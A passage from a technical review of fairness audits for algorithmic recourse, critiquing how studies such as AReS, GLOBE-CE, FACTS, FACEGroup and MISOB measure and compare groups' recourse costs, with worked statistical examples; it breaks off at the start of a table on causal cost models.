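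The way the study calculates gaps adds a further problem. If a gap favors the disadvantaged group, Cavus and Yardimci record it as zero. Random variation then no longer cancels out. If the true gap is zero and the measured gap varies around it in a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the recorded gap averages

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma.$$

A search whose results are twice as noisy would therefore appear to have twice the bias, even if it favored neither group. What-If may well be noisier than MOC, since it depends on which real records are nearby. For German Credit, the samples were 14 and 22 people. If both groups have equal spread, the standard deviation of the measured gap is about a third of the standard deviation between individuals, and the recorded gap would average 14% of the latter even with no true gap. Some samples in the other four datasets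 must also have had fewer than 50 people, because two full samples of 50 in each would have produced 3,600 counterfactuals, more than the whole study has.

Recording gaps in only one direction also assumes that the researchers have correctly identified the disadvantaged group. On HELOC, the group treated as disadvantaged is people with shorter credit histories, but the original models accepted them 1.65 to 1.78 times as often as people with longer histories. A recourse gap against people with longer histories would count as zero.

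The p-values may also be too low. The study uses the Friedman test, which ranks the methods within each block of comparable results. Its statistic cannot exceed the number of blocks multiplied by one less than the number of methods. With the five datasets as blocks, the maximum is 10 for three search methods and 15 for four training conditions, but the study reports 11.09 and 15.29. The tests must therefore have used more than five blocks, perhaps one for each combination of dataset and model. Blocks that share a dataset are not independent, and treating them as independent makes differences look more certain than they are.

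*counterfactuals* (2023), which presents software that includes all three methods, found no method superior in all situations. For the models in this study, an auditor could use exact solvers instead. Khouna and colleagues tested their solver with several measures of distance, and its slowest median time for a common type of ensemble was 11.6 seconds. The 3,357 counterfactuals come from about 1,100 pairs of a person and a model, so finding the minimum cost for every pair would take less than four hours at that speed. Subtracting these minimums from the costs that the three methods found would show how much of each gap was search error.

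A search method can itself be unfair in one sense. If a lender uses What-If to advise rejected applicants, a woman might hear that she needs $5,000 more in savings when $2,000 would be enough. The lender's advice, not its model, could then cause her to spend years saving money she did not need.

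## Experiments with people who read recourse summaries

Even accurate recourse costs can lead to a wrong finding if the audit's reader misunderstands them. The AReS, GLOBE-CE and GLANCE papers each report small experiments with people who read their summaries. These experiments give some idea of whether readers struggle more with inflated costs or with missing information about how many people face each cost.

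### Two models and two kinds of summary

Ley and colleagues recruited 24 people with a background in AI and machine learning for an online study. Half, chosen at random, saw summaries from AReS, and the other half saw summaries from GLOBE-CE. After a short tutorial, everyone judged the same two models. For each, they answered a multiple-choice question about whether the recourse rules were biased and then explained their answer in writing.

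Seven people, three in the AReS group and four in the GLOBE-CE group, failed a question that tested their understanding of the concepts. That is a high failure rate for people with this background who had just read a tutorial. The researchers excluded those seven, plus one more AReS reader to keep the groups equal, which left eight people in each group.

| Model and answer | AReS readers | GLOBE-CE readers | Two-sided p-value |
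|---|---|---|---|
| Black Box 1: reported a bias | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 1.00 |
| Black Box 1: described it correctly | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0.001 |
| Black Box 2: reported a bias | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0.12 |
| Black Box 2: described it correctly | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.08 |

The p-values are not from the paper. They come from Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often random assignment alone would produce a split at least this uneven. For Black Box 1, seven of the 16 people described the bias correctly. If the type of summary made no difference, the chance that all seven would be in the GLOBE-CE group is

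$$\binom{8}{7} \Big/ \binom{16}{7} = \frac{8}{11{,}440} \approx 0.0007.$$

Including the equally uneven split in the other direction doubles this to about 0.001.

Both groups saw the same rules for Black Box 1, the decision tree in which women face the harsher rule but men have the higher average cost. Only the GLOBE-CE readers saw the cost of each rule and the share of people who needed it. The comparison therefore tests how to report recourse, not how well either method searches for it.

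Without the shares, AReS readers could not work out the averages, so a correct answer would have been a guess. The more telling result is that seven of the eight reported a bias anyway. Some of their answers may have been defensible, because the question was about bias "in the presented recourse rules" and the women's rules do require more. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that AReS reveals the biased model, but they counted an answer as correct only if it described the bias in recourse costs, which is against men.

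Black Box 2 is a linear model trained on the HELOC home equity loan data. Ley and colleagues added an invented group called *ForeignWorker* and made its recourse costs higher. Because the model is linear, they could calculate the true minimum costs. GLOBE-CE found costs close to these minimums, while AReS found higher ones. Seven of the eight people who read AReS summaries said the bias was hard to describe.

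The evidence from Black Box 2 is so weak that it depends on the one AReS reader whom the researchers left out to make the groups equal in size. Without that person, the p-value for correct descriptions is 0.08. With them, it would be 0.03 if they had described the bias incorrectly, or 0.13 if they had described it correctly. The study was also too small to detect even a large effect reliably. If no AReS readers and half of all GLOBE-CE readers could describe the bias, an experiment with eight people per group would produce a p-value below 0.05 only 36% of the time.

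### Whether inflated costs misled readers

Ley and colleagues conclude from Black Box 2 that costs above the minimum lead to misleading conclusions about recourse. Such costs can mislead, but the experiment doesn't show that they misled these readers, because the two sets of readers saw different displays as well as different costs. GLOBE-CE readers saw charts of coverage against cost, the spread of individual costs in each group and the average change each group needed, while AReS readers saw if-then rules. In a caption, the researchers link readers' success to seeing the cost distributions.

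Low coverage is another possible explanation. In the researchers' benchmark, AReS covered only 4.8% of rejected people on the HELOC data with logistic regression, a linear model like Black Box 2. If its coverage was similarly low for Black Box 2, its rules described very few of the people readers were supposed to compare.

Separating these explanations would take at least four groups of readers, one for each combination of costs (near-minimum or inflated) and display (charts or rules). Coverage would have to be the same for all four. If inflated costs mislead people, readers who see them should do worse than readers who see near-minimum costs, whether the costs appear in charts or rules.

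The AReS readers of Black Box 2 also seem to have been more uncertain than misled. An auditor who finds a summary hard to interpret is probably more likely to look for more evidence than one who is confident in a wrong answer. The results for Black Box 1, where every cost was exact but the shares were missing, are a clearer sign of misplaced confidence.

### The original AReS study

Rawal and Lakkaraju had earlier tested AReS in an online study with 21 people, using the bail model they had built to be harsher on defendants who are not Caucasian. Some participants saw the AReS summary. The others saw individual actions found by AR-LIME, averaged within each racial group. AR-LIME fits a simple linear model around each person and then uses the solver of Ustun and colleagues to find an action.

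Participants could answer that the model was biased, that it was not, or that it was hard to determine. Two evaluators independently judged each written description, and the researchers dropped the one response on which the evaluators disagreed. The percentages imply that 10 people remained in each group. Rawal and Lakkaraju later introduced racial bias into a neural network and a logistic regression model by trial and error, then ran similar tests with 36 more people.

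| Model | Reported a bias: AReS | Reported a bias: AR-LIME | Described it correctly: AReS | Described it correctly: AR-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed bail model | 90% | 20% | 70% | 0% |
| Neural network | 89% | 44% | 56% | 11% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 89% | 67% | 44% |

For the bail model, the difference in correct descriptions is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003, again by Fisher's test). But AReS recovered the model exactly, while the averages from AR-LIME were wrong. Rawal and Lakkaraju say these averages were misleading and that the participants' answers reflected this. The result shows that people do better with a correct summary than with an incorrect one, but not whether rules are easier to read than averages, because the two summaries contained different information.

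The follow-up tests suggest that errors in the averages were part of the problem. AR-LIME's linear approximation should be most accurate when the model is itself linear, and its readers did much better with logistic regression than with the neural network. This indirectly supports the view that poor estimates of recourse hurt readers, although the bias may have been easier to spot in one model than in the other. The samples were also small. The paper doesn't give the group sizes, but the percentages fit nine people per group, which would make the p-value for correct descriptions 0.13 for the neural network and 0.64 for logistic regression.

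Readers of AReS summaries did well with the bail model and badly with Black Box 1, probably more because of differences between the models than between the readers. Counting the changes in each rule is enough to compare average costs in the bail model, but not in Black Box 1.

### How many actions readers want

A summary with more actions can give each person a lower-cost option, but it is also harder to read. Rawal and Lakkaraju found that the accuracy of their summaries stopped improving at about 10 to 15 rules. They cite earlier research to argue that people can understand rule sets of that size, but they did not test this in their own study.

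Kavouras and colleagues asked 55 people, mainly PhD students and machine learning researchers, to rank three kinds of summary: GLANCE with three actions, GLOBE-CE limited to three actions, and the usual GLOBE-CE, with 58 to 526 actions. They combined the rankings with a *Borda count*, which gives a summary more points the higher each person ranks it. GLANCE scored 473, the usual GLOBE-CE scored 277, and the three-action GLOBE-CE scored 241.

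Participants preferred GLANCE even though the longer GLOBE-CE summaries had higher coverage and lower costs. The three-action version of GLOBE-CE came last. Limiting GLOBE-CE to three actions sharply reduces its coverage and raises its costs, so participants seem to have wanted a short list that also worked for most people. The experiment included no lists between three and 58 actions, so it can't show where a summary becomes too long.

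The participants also compared pairs of methods with the methods' names hidden. When a competitor matched GLANCE on either coverage or cost and beat it on the other, or beat it on both, 74.5% still chose GLANCE, saying that its results varied less. This could be a sensible choice for a lender that has to give advice, but it shows that people may prefer a summary that overstates recourse costs more. Some participants also found costs hard to interpret without knowing more about the setting. The study measured preferences and did not test whether people could use a summary to identify the group with higher recourse costs.

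### Developers testing their own tools

The developers' own method won in each of these studies. AReS beat AR-LIME in 2020, GLOBE-CE beat AReS in 2023 and GLANCE beat GLOBE-CE in 2026. The experiments were not necessarily unfair, but developers tend to choose tests that favor the feature they set out to improve. Rawal and Lakkaraju wrote their bail model in the same format as AReS summaries, Ley and colleagues built Black Box 1 so that the shares would matter, and Kavouras and colleagues compared their short list with lists of up to 526 actions. An independent team could choose the models before seeing how each tool performed on them.

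Every model in the AReS and GLOBE-CE studies was also biased by design. A participant who always reported bias would have got a perfect score for detecting it, so the studies can't measure how often a summary leads people to see bias where there is none. Measuring this would require some models in which the groups have equal costs.

Researchers who invent a group such as *ForeignWorker* know the right answer in advance and can make the cost gap as large as they like. A large gap may be easier to see than the gaps in real lending data. The label could also help readers answer correctly, because they may already expect a model to disadvantage foreign workers. In Black Box 1, similar expectations could have misled readers, since many people would expect a biased model to disadvantage women. Researchers could measure the effect of expectations by swapping the group labels for half of the participants.

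### Newer experiments with people outside machine learning

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 include people closer to those who would use an audit or be affected by one, but they test other kinds of fairness information. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The participants used a dashboard that showed how fairly an algorithm suggested vacancies to different groups, according to four measures and an overall score. The job candidates were synthetic, with biases built in, so the researchers knew which groups were worse off.

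Participants chose a characteristic, such as age or gender, and had to name the group that faced the most bias. Of the 70 participants, 42 answered correctly and 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the characteristic instead of the group. The other 14 answered incorrectly, but only four of them named the wrong group. The two kinds of participants did about equally well.

People who understood the measures better were no more likely to name the right group. After participants used the dashboard, their median result on a test of understanding was only 43%, but they could see which group had the worst score without knowing what the score meant. Of understanding, effort and time spent on the task, only time significantly predicted whether participants named the right group, although those who did were also younger on average.

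Readers of a dashboard of recourse costs might similarly see, correctly, that women have the higher mean cost without realizing that the mean excludes people for whom the search found no action.

Familiarity with fairness measures may not prevent this. Verheyden and colleagues found that people who already knew about these measures felt they understood the dashboard better (a correlation of 0.51), but the link with their test scores was much weaker (0.20) and not statistically significant. They recommend building short comprehension questions into such tools. The GLOBE-CE study used a question like this to exclude participants, but an auditor could use one to see which parts of a report need more explanation.

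*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) studies how fairness information affects the fairness of people's own decisions. Participants made parole decisions without AI advice, with it, or with both advice and an explanation indicating low or high bias. The effect on decisions matters because an audit is of little use if it doesn't change what its readers decide. A similar experiment on recourse could ask loan officers whether to approve a model for use, before and after they see its recourse costs.

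Other researchers ask people what fairness should mean. *I think this is fair* (2025) examines how 30 people, 14 of whom had applied for loans, decided which characteristics to protect, which fairness measures to use and how large a difference to accept. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) involved 18 people, some with loan experience. In the recourse studies, the developers made these choices. In Black Box 1, whether men or women appear worse off depends on the cost cap, so an answer the developers marked wrong might be right under a cap that borrowers would choose.

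## Audits that apply several cost measures to the same data

Two auditors can reach opposite conclusions about the same people, even when the costs are exact and the auditors read them carefully, because there are several reasonable ways to summarize a group's costs. Kavouras and colleagues compare some of these summaries in their work on FACTS (Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups), an auditing method that scores many small groups on several measures at once. They begin with an example of ten employees.

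### Ten employees and one outlier

A company uses a model to pick employees for promotion, based on the value of the contracts they handle and how efficiently they complete projects. The model rejects five employees from each of two racial groups, A and B. Each employee's cost of recourse is their distance to the decision boundary. The costs are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 in group A, and 1, 1, 1, 2 and 6 in group B.

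| Measure | Group A | Group B | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 2.0 | 2.2 | B |
| Median cost | 2 | 1 | A |
| Share with recourse at a cost of 2 or less | 60% | 80% | A |
| Share with recourse at a cost of 3 or less | 100% | 80% | B |
| Cost at which 80% have recourse | 3 | 2 | A |
| Cost at which everyone has recourse | 3 | 6 | B |

Group B has the higher mean only because of the employee whose cost is 6. If that cost were 5, the means would be equal, and if it were 4, group A would have the higher mean. An auditor who sets a cap of 2 would get the same result whether that cost was 4 or 6.

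All the rows come from one curve per group. Let $F_A(c)$ be the share of group A's rejected members who have recourse at a cost of $c$ or less, and $F_B(c)$ the same for group B. An auditor can compare the groups' shares at a chosen budget or their costs at a chosen share. As in Black Box 1, the gap in mean cost combines the gaps in share at every cost. Group B's share is 20 percentage points higher than group A's from a cost of 1 to a cost of 3 and 20 points lower from 3 to 6, so its mean cost is higher by 0.2.

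The strictest measure in FACTS requires the two curves to be identical. It uses the largest vertical gap between them,

$$D = \max_c \left| F_A(c) - F_B(c) \right|,$$

which statisticians call the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For the ten employees, $D$ is 0.2. The absolute value removes the direction, and here the curves are 20 points apart in both directions, so $D$ shows that the groups differ but not which is worse off.

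Small samples produce gaps by chance, so FACTS treats a model as fair if $D$ is below

$$\sqrt{-\ln\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)\frac{n_A+n_B}{2\,n_A n_B}},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the group sizes and $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms. With five people per group and an $\alpha$ of 0.05, the threshold is 0.86, so even an 80-point gap would count as fair. A 20-point gap would exceed the threshold only with at least 93 people in each group. For small groups, a result below the threshold means that the data are too thin to show a difference, which is much weaker than showing that the model is fair.

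### People without recourse

Suppose the employee whose cost was 6 has no recourse. If the auditor assigns that person a fixed maximum cost, group B has the higher mean whenever that cost is above 5. The auditor could instead use the *conditional mean*, the average cost among people who have recourse.

The conditional mean is $(1+1+1+2)/4 = 1.25$ for group B and 2.0 for group A, so group B now appears much better off. But a model can look better on the conditional mean by leaving people without recourse, and using a fixed cost for those people makes the result depend on an invented number.

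### One action for a whole group

So far, each employee has taken the action that costs them least. Kavouras and colleagues call this the *micro viewpoint*. In their *macro viewpoint*, someone else applies a single action to a whole group, as when a company runs a training program or a government cuts a tax. The company or government then bears the cost, and the question is how many people the action helps. A group's score is

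$$\max_{a}\ \text{share of the group's rejected members whom action } a \text{ gets accepted}.$$

The two viewpoints can give different results. Kavouras and colleagues select a subset of the ten employees in which individual costs have the same distribution in both groups. The shortest route to promotion is more valuable contracts in group A and greater efficiency in group B. A productivity course could therefore get two-thirds of the selected group B employees promoted but none of those in group A.

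The formula might not reveal this, because it picks the best action for each group separately. If a course on winning contracts worked for two-thirds of the group A employees, both groups would score two-thirds. That result makes sense if the company can run both courses. If it can afford only one, the auditor should compare how each course affects the two groups.

### The FACTS audit of the Adult data

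Kavouras and colleagues applied FACTS to a logistic regression model trained on the Adult income data. The test data included 10,205 people with an unfavorable prediction. Among these people, FACTS looked for subgroups defined by combinations of characteristics that at least 1% of the men and at least 1% of the women shared. It found 12,880 subgroups, many of which overlapped. It then tried actions based on combinations that were common among people with a favorable prediction.

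Everyone in a subgroup starts with the same values for the features that an action changes, so the action costs the same for all of them. A badly chosen cost function therefore does less harm, since an error in the cost of changing jobs applies equally to the men and women in a subgroup. The error can still distort the comparison if the men need to change jobs and the women need to work longer hours.

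The researchers set the costs by hand, weighting a change in age at 10, in marital status at 5, in occupation at 4 and in capital gains at 1. They also used two thresholds, 30% and 70%, for the share of a group that an action must help. Kavouras and colleagues describe these thresholds as arbitrary. The table shows how three subgroups ranked for unfairness on six of the measures, and which sex was worse off.

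| Measure | Never-married white people aged 41–50, not living with family | Married white clerical workers, full-time in the private sector | Salespeople aged 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of helping 70% | 1st (men) | 12th (women) | Fair |
| Number of actions that help 70% | 6th (men) | 1st (women) | Fair |
| Cost of helping 30% | Fair | Fair | 1st (women) |
| Share with recourse at any cost | 2,950th (men) | 10,063rd (women) | 275th (women) |
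| Share with recourse within a budget of 5 | Fair | 2,806th (women) | 70th (women) |
| Conditional mean cost | Fair | 3,145th (women) | Fair |

Each subgroup ranks first on one measure, but on at least one other it is rated fair or ranks in the thousands. Kavouras and colleagues conclude that the measures reflect different kinds of difficulty. That partly explains the disagreement, but some of it comes from how the scores work.

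Subgroups often tie for first place because FACTS gives an infinite score to any subgroup where an action reaches the threshold for one sex and no action does for the other. The tie includes 1,673 subgroups, or 13% of the total, when the measure is the cost of helping 30%, and 301 when it is the cost of helping 70%.

Small changes to a threshold can also change the results. In the first subgroup, getting married works for 70.5% of women, while no action reaches 70% for men. This gives an infinite score, although the shares of men and women with recourse differ by only 11 percentage points. In the second, eight actions meet the 70% threshold for men and two meet it for women. But nearly all of the men's actions work for exactly 70% of men, while both of the women's work for 74.5% of women, so raising the threshold to 71% would eliminate the men's advantage.

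The third subgroup's results are inconsistent. Becoming a manager works for 39.7% of the men, and no action works for even 30% of the women, so more actions must meet the 30% threshold for men than for women. Yet the published table lists this subgroup as fair on the number of actions at that threshold.

Some measures agree closely across all 12,880 subgroups. The subgroup that ranks first by the share with recourse at any cost is also at or very near the top by the share with recourse within a budget and by the largest vertical gap. But the 764 subgroups that tie for first place by conditional mean are, on average, 72% of the way down the ranking by share with recourse.

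The conditional mean also makes bias against women and bias against men look almost equally common. When subgroups are ranked by the share of people with recourse, the most unfair tenth includes 1,040 biased against women and 39 biased against men. When they are ranked by conditional mean, the numbers are 565 and 540. One likely reason is that the conditional mean leaves out women without recourse, so women's average cost may be low even in a subgroup where few of them have recourse.

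Some top-ranked subgroups are also very small. On the COMPAS data, men over 45 with a felony charge and no juvenile record tie with other subgroups for first place by conditional mean. Reducing the charge to a misdemeanor would change the prediction for 7.14% of the white men and none of the Black men, which gives an infinite score. The published percentages imply that this is one white man out of 14 and no Black men out of 31. One subgroup that ranks first by number of actions contains two white defendants and six Black defendants. An auditor who searches thousands of subgroups will find some large differences by chance, so a high rank is a reason to look for more data on that subgroup before calling the model biased.

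### Measuring over a range of settings

Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2025), in *FACEGroup*, object that FACTS measures fairness only at specific settings, such as a single threshold. This objection applies to most of the measures in FACTS, but not to the largest vertical gap, which already uses every cost.

FACEGroup connects records in the data by small, permitted changes. A person has recourse if a chain of these changes leads to an accepted record. The method then picks a few accepted records to serve as targets for a whole group, and an audit can vary the number of targets, the maximum cost and the coverage. Each of its three main measures holds one of these fixed and calculates the area under a curve:

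- *kAUC* fixes the number of targets and measures coverage as the maximum cost rises.
- *dAUC* fixes the maximum cost and measures coverage as the number of targets rises.
- *cAUC* fixes the coverage and measures cost as the number of targets rises.

The method also reports *saturation points*, beyond which a higher cost limit or more targets bring no further improvement. On the Adult data, with an XGBoost model, the lowest cost at which each group reached a given coverage was as follows.

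| Coverage | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.55 | 1.40 |

An auditor who stopped at 75% coverage would see almost no difference in cost, but at full coverage the men's cost is more than twice the women's. However, FACEGroup defines a group's cost as the highest cost any covered member faces, so the figure of 1.40 could come from a single man, like the outlier among the ten employees. "Full coverage" also leaves out people who cannot reach any accepted record, because the researchers removed them before the audit.

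Comparing the areas under the curves avoids having to pick one threshold, but it can hide differences. Between costs of 1 and 5, the curves for the ten employees have the same area because group B's lead at low costs cancels its deficit at higher costs. The group with the larger area can also change with the number of targets. In the Adult data, men have the better kAUC with one target (0.54 compared with 0.50), but women are slightly ahead with 13 targets (0.92 compared with 0.91).

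### Measures that ignore cost

Kavouras and colleagues also propose measures that need no cost function, because people who disagree about costs can end up disagreeing about whether a model is fair. In their example, one action raises an employee's contract value by 100,000 and efficiency by 5%, and another raises contract value by 5,000 and efficiency by 10%. One employee can get promoted only through the first action, while a colleague can use either. It is hard to say which action is easier. If the first is easier, both employees face the same cost, but if the second is easier, the colleague faces a lower cost.

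The colleague is therefore never worse off, whatever the two actions cost, and an auditor can see this by counting options. FACTS has two measures of this kind:

- *Equal effectiveness* compares the groups' coverage.
- *Equal choice for recourse* compares the number of actions that work for at least a given share of each group.

The example is convincing because the colleague has every option the first employee has, plus another. Counting options is less reliable when the groups have different options. A group that can choose among three difficult actions has more choice than a group with two easy ones, but still has a harder time.

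In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Kavouras and colleagues state that these measures assume every action costs the same for everyone. The measures therefore do use a cost function, but a flat one. The list of actions also acts as a cap on cost, because leaving an action off the list has the same effect as setting its cost too high.

Like any coverage measure, equal effectiveness misses any gap that is purely about cost. Equal choice can miss one too. Suppose a one-week course would get every rejected member of group A accepted but nobody in group B, while a two-year degree would work for every rejected member of B but nobody in A. Each group has one action that works, so the model counts as perfectly fair under equal choice.

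Equal choice can sometimes detect a cost gap indirectly, when larger versions of the same action also work. Suppose the list contains savings increases from $1,000 to $10,000 in steps of $1,000. If everyone in group A needs $2,000 more and everyone in group B needs $8,000 more, nine actions work for A and three for B. But the size of the difference depends on how the auditor writes the list. With steps of $500, 17 actions work for A and five for B, so the gap grows from six to 12 even though the model and the applicants are the same.

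These measures are most useful for finding groups with few options or none. Kavouras and colleagues suggest equal choice when assigning costs would be cumbersome or unethical.

### Including the people whom the model accepts

The measures in FACTS and FACEGroup cover only the people whom the model rejects. Barrainkua and colleagues argue that this omits a major source of unfairness, because a group whose members face rejection more often needs recourse more often. They multiply the mean cost by the rejection rate to get the population-wide recourse cost:

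$$C_g = (1 - \text{acceptance rate of group } g) \times \text{mean recourse cost in group } g.$$

Suppose a lender receives 2,000 applications from each of two groups and rejects 100 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. Every rejected person has a recourse cost of 3.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | 5% | 50% |
| Mean recourse cost | 3 | 3 |
| Population-wide recourse cost | 0.15 | 1.50 |

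The mean cost is the same in both groups, but the population-wide cost is ten times as high in group B. Barrainkua and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied Gupta and colleagues' method for equalizing mean costs to synthetic data. The groups had similar mean costs, but one had a much higher population-wide cost because the model rejected more of its members.

Multiplying a group's rejection rate by its mean recourse cost can also hide differences between groups. If a lender rejects 10% of one group at a mean cost of 10 and 50% of another at a mean cost of 2, both groups have a population-wide cost of 1, even though the first has a few people in a very difficult position and the second has many in a moderately difficult one. The product is therefore informative only alongside the rejection rate and the mean cost.

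The population-wide cost also doesn't distinguish mistaken rejections from correct ones. *Social burden* does, because it counts only people who truly qualify:

$$B_g = (1 - \text{true positive rate of group } g) \times \text{mean cost among qualified people whom the model rejects}.$$

The *true positive rate* is the share of a group's qualified members whom the model accepts. Suppose 1,900 people in each group of the lending example would repay a loan. If the 100 people rejected in group A are the 100 who would not repay, that group has no social burden. In group B, at least 900 of the 1,000 rejections are mistakes, so the social burden is at least $3 \times 900/1{,}900 \approx 1.42$. But if only 1,000 people in group B would repay and the lender rejects exactly the other 1,000, its social burden is zero. Group B's population-wide cost is 1.50 in both cases.

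Social burden therefore better identifies harm caused by the model's mistakes, but it requires knowing who is qualified, and a lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The measure also leaves out unqualified people, who may have just as much interest in knowing how to qualify.

Boxer and Neill (2025), in *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles*, show that other disparities can remain after a developer equalizes mean recourse cost. They trained a model on simulated mortgage data to be accurate and to equalize mean cost for women and men. The remaining cost gap was only 0.011, but in a balanced sample of applicants, the model rejected 90% of qualified women and 70% of qualified men. It approved 18% of unqualified men and no unqualified women. Among the qualified applicants it rejected, the share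 of women with any recourse was 24 percentage points lower than the share of men.

Boxer and Neill instead give everyone a score. An accepted person scores 0, a rejected person with no recourse scores 1, and a rejected person with recourse at cost $c$ scores

$$b = \frac{e^{c/\lambda}-1}{e^{c/\lambda}+1}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value they use, a cost of 0.1 gives a score of 0.46 and a cost of 0.2 gives 0.76. The average includes everyone, and people without recourse don't make it infinite. But the choice of $\lambda$ determines how much better very costly recourse scores than no recourse.

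They used this score to train models on three datasets. On law school data, a model trained to equalize mean cost had a coverage gap of 93 percentage points between Black and white students, while their own method provided recourse to every rejected student. The model trained with their method had an average error rate of 45%, compared with 41% for a model trained only for accuracy and 50% for guessing. On the mortgage data, all five types of model had error rates of 50% to 51%, averaged over 50 runs, so those results are weak evidence about models that a lender would want to use.

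### A wider gap with a lower burden

A smaller gap is not always an improvement, because a developer can close it by raising the better-off group's burden without helping anyone. Barrainkua and colleagues therefore also report the burden of the worst-off group and propose a training method, MISOB, that aims to lower it.

MISOB trains a model, finds the qualified people whom it rejects and gives them more weight in the next round. If $b_i$ is person $i$'s burden and $N$ is the number of people in the batch, the weight is

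$$1 + \alpha N \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}.$$

In the main experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.3. In a batch of 100 people, someone with 10% of the total burden has a weight of $1 + 0.3 \times 100 \times 0.1 = 4$, compared with 1 for someone with no burden. The method doesn't use race or gender.

The researchers tested MISOB on the Adult data with a neural network, treating people who earned more than $50,000 as qualified. They compared it with an unadjusted model and with *post-processing*, which randomly changes some of the model's decisions so that true positive rates match across groups. They estimated costs with Growing Spheres, which samples points at increasing distances from each person until it finds one that the model accepts. The results below compare racial groups.

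| | Unadjusted | Post-processing | MISOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social burden of the worst-off group | 4.56 | 4.96 | 3.01 |
| Gap in social burden | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Lowest true positive rate | 27% | 37% | 52% |
| Gap in true positive rate (points) | 8 | 0 | 11 |
| Accuracy | 81% | 80% | 82% |

MISOB lowered every group's burden, but judged by the gap alone it made the model far less fair, because the difference between groups rose from 0.03 to 0.85. The worst-off group's burden fell from 4.56 to 3.01. The best-off group's burden, calculated by subtracting the gap from the worst-off group's burden, fell more, from 4.53 to 2.16.

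Barrainkua and colleagues tested MISOB on the Adult data with three search methods, grouping people by race, by gender and by both together. MISOB lowered the worst-off group's burden in all nine combinations but widened the gap between groups in six. Someone who cares mainly about how the worst-off group fares should prefer MISOB in all nine, but someone who objects to the inequality itself might not, particularly as the gap in acceptance rates also grew.

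Most of the improvement probably came from accepting more qualified people, while recourse stayed about as difficult for those still rejected. If the group with the highest burden also has the lowest true positive rate, the average cost among its rejected qualified members was about 6.2 before ($4.56/0.73$) and 6.3 after ($3.01/0.48$). A lender can also accept more people by lowering its approval threshold, and a model that accepted everyone would have no social burden. MISOB's 82% accuracy shows that it did not come close to accepting everyone, but comparing it with a model that only lowers the threshold would show how much the reweighting adds.

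Search error also affects these figures. For the same unadjusted models, the worst-off racial group's burden was 4.56 with Growing Spheres, 1.28 with a search based on gradient descent and 6.25 with one that favors realistic records. If all three searches covered the same people under the same limits, at least two of them greatly overstated the minimum costs. MISOB reduced the burden with each search, so the finding that it lowers burden is more reliable than any of the amounts.

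### Equal true positive rates and higher burdens

Post-processing to match true positive rates raised the worst-off group's social burden in eight of the nine combinations on the Adult data, even though the true positive rate is part of the formula for that burden. With gender groups and Growing Spheres, the burden rose from 4.73 to 24.46. This fits Cavus and Yardimci's finding that fairer predictions do not reliably bring fairer recourse.

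The evidence is weaker than the count of eight suggests. The 24.46 figure had a standard deviation of 25.08 across ten runs. When the researchers grouped people by gender, or by race and gender together, the post-processed models accepted no qualified people, so the true positive rates were equal at zero in every group. When they grouped people by race alone, the lowest true positive rate averaged 37% with a standard deviation of 51 points, about as large as ten values between 0% and 100% can produce. The models probably accepted almost all qualified people in some runs and almost none in others. These results show that post-processing can fail badly, but they do not show how it affects recourse when it works as intended.

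Small samples add to the uncertainty. On the German credit data, with a neural network and Growing Spheres, the worst-off group's burden was 30.92 for the unadjusted model and 13.78 for MISOB. The standard deviations were 61.27 and 39.10, so the apparent improvement could easily be noise.

Barrainkua and colleagues found a less extreme case in the Give Me Some Credit data, where they compared people aged 30 or under with older people. The unadjusted neural network accepted about 30% of qualified people in one group and 63% in the other. After post-processing, the rates were about 25% and 26%. The gap nearly disappeared because both rates fell, the higher one by much more. With Growing Spheres, the worst-off group's burden rose from 3.27 to 5.32. The network was poor, with 56% accuracy before post-processing and 53% after it, on data where guessing would give 50%. Still, an auditor who tracked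 only the gap in true positive rates would have recorded a large improvement in fairness.

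## Causal and individual evidence on whether measured cost reflects real difficulty

All the measures so far take the cost function as given. If that function doesn't reflect real difficulty well, even an exactly computed minimum cost can be misleading.

Suppose a lender requires $6,000 more in savings from every rejected applicant. Members of group A can save $500 a month, while members of group B, who pay higher rents, can save $100. Any cost function based only on their records gives both groups the same cost, because the records need the same change. But saving the money takes one year in group A and five years in group B. Measured cost can even be lower for the group that needs more time. If members of group B needed only $2,000 more, their measured cost would be a third of group A's, but they would need 20 months to save the money, compared with 12 for group A.

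Barrainkua and colleagues note that the same formal change may take some people more effort than others. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) objects to treating distance from the decision boundary as effort at all, because that distance changes whenever the lender changes its model, while effort should depend only on a person's own history. Recourse cost has to depend on the model, since it describes the change a person needs for the model to approve them. But personal history matters too. The five years in group B depend on rent, which the lender's records may not include.

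### Changes that cause other changes

Most audits treat features as if people could change each one separately. Von Kügelgen and colleagues object that one change often causes others, as when a raise leads to higher savings. They therefore measure the cost of an *intervention*, which sets some features directly and lets the effects spread to the rest. Calculating those effects requires a *structural causal model*, which has one equation per feature. Each equation combines the feature's causes with a background term for everything else about the person.

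Consider again the hypothetical applicant with an income of $40,000 and savings of $4,000. She is 12 points short, and each extra $1,000 adds 1 point if it is income and 2 points if it is savings. Suppose that, in thousands of dollars,

$$\text{savings} = b \times (\text{income} - 40) + u,$$

where $u$ is her background term, 4, and $b$ is the share of a raise that people in her group save. In group A, $b$ is 0.5. In group B, whose members support more relatives, it is 0. Suppose also that income is the only feature she can change directly.

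| | Raise needed if savings stay fixed | Raise needed if savings respond |
|---|---|---|
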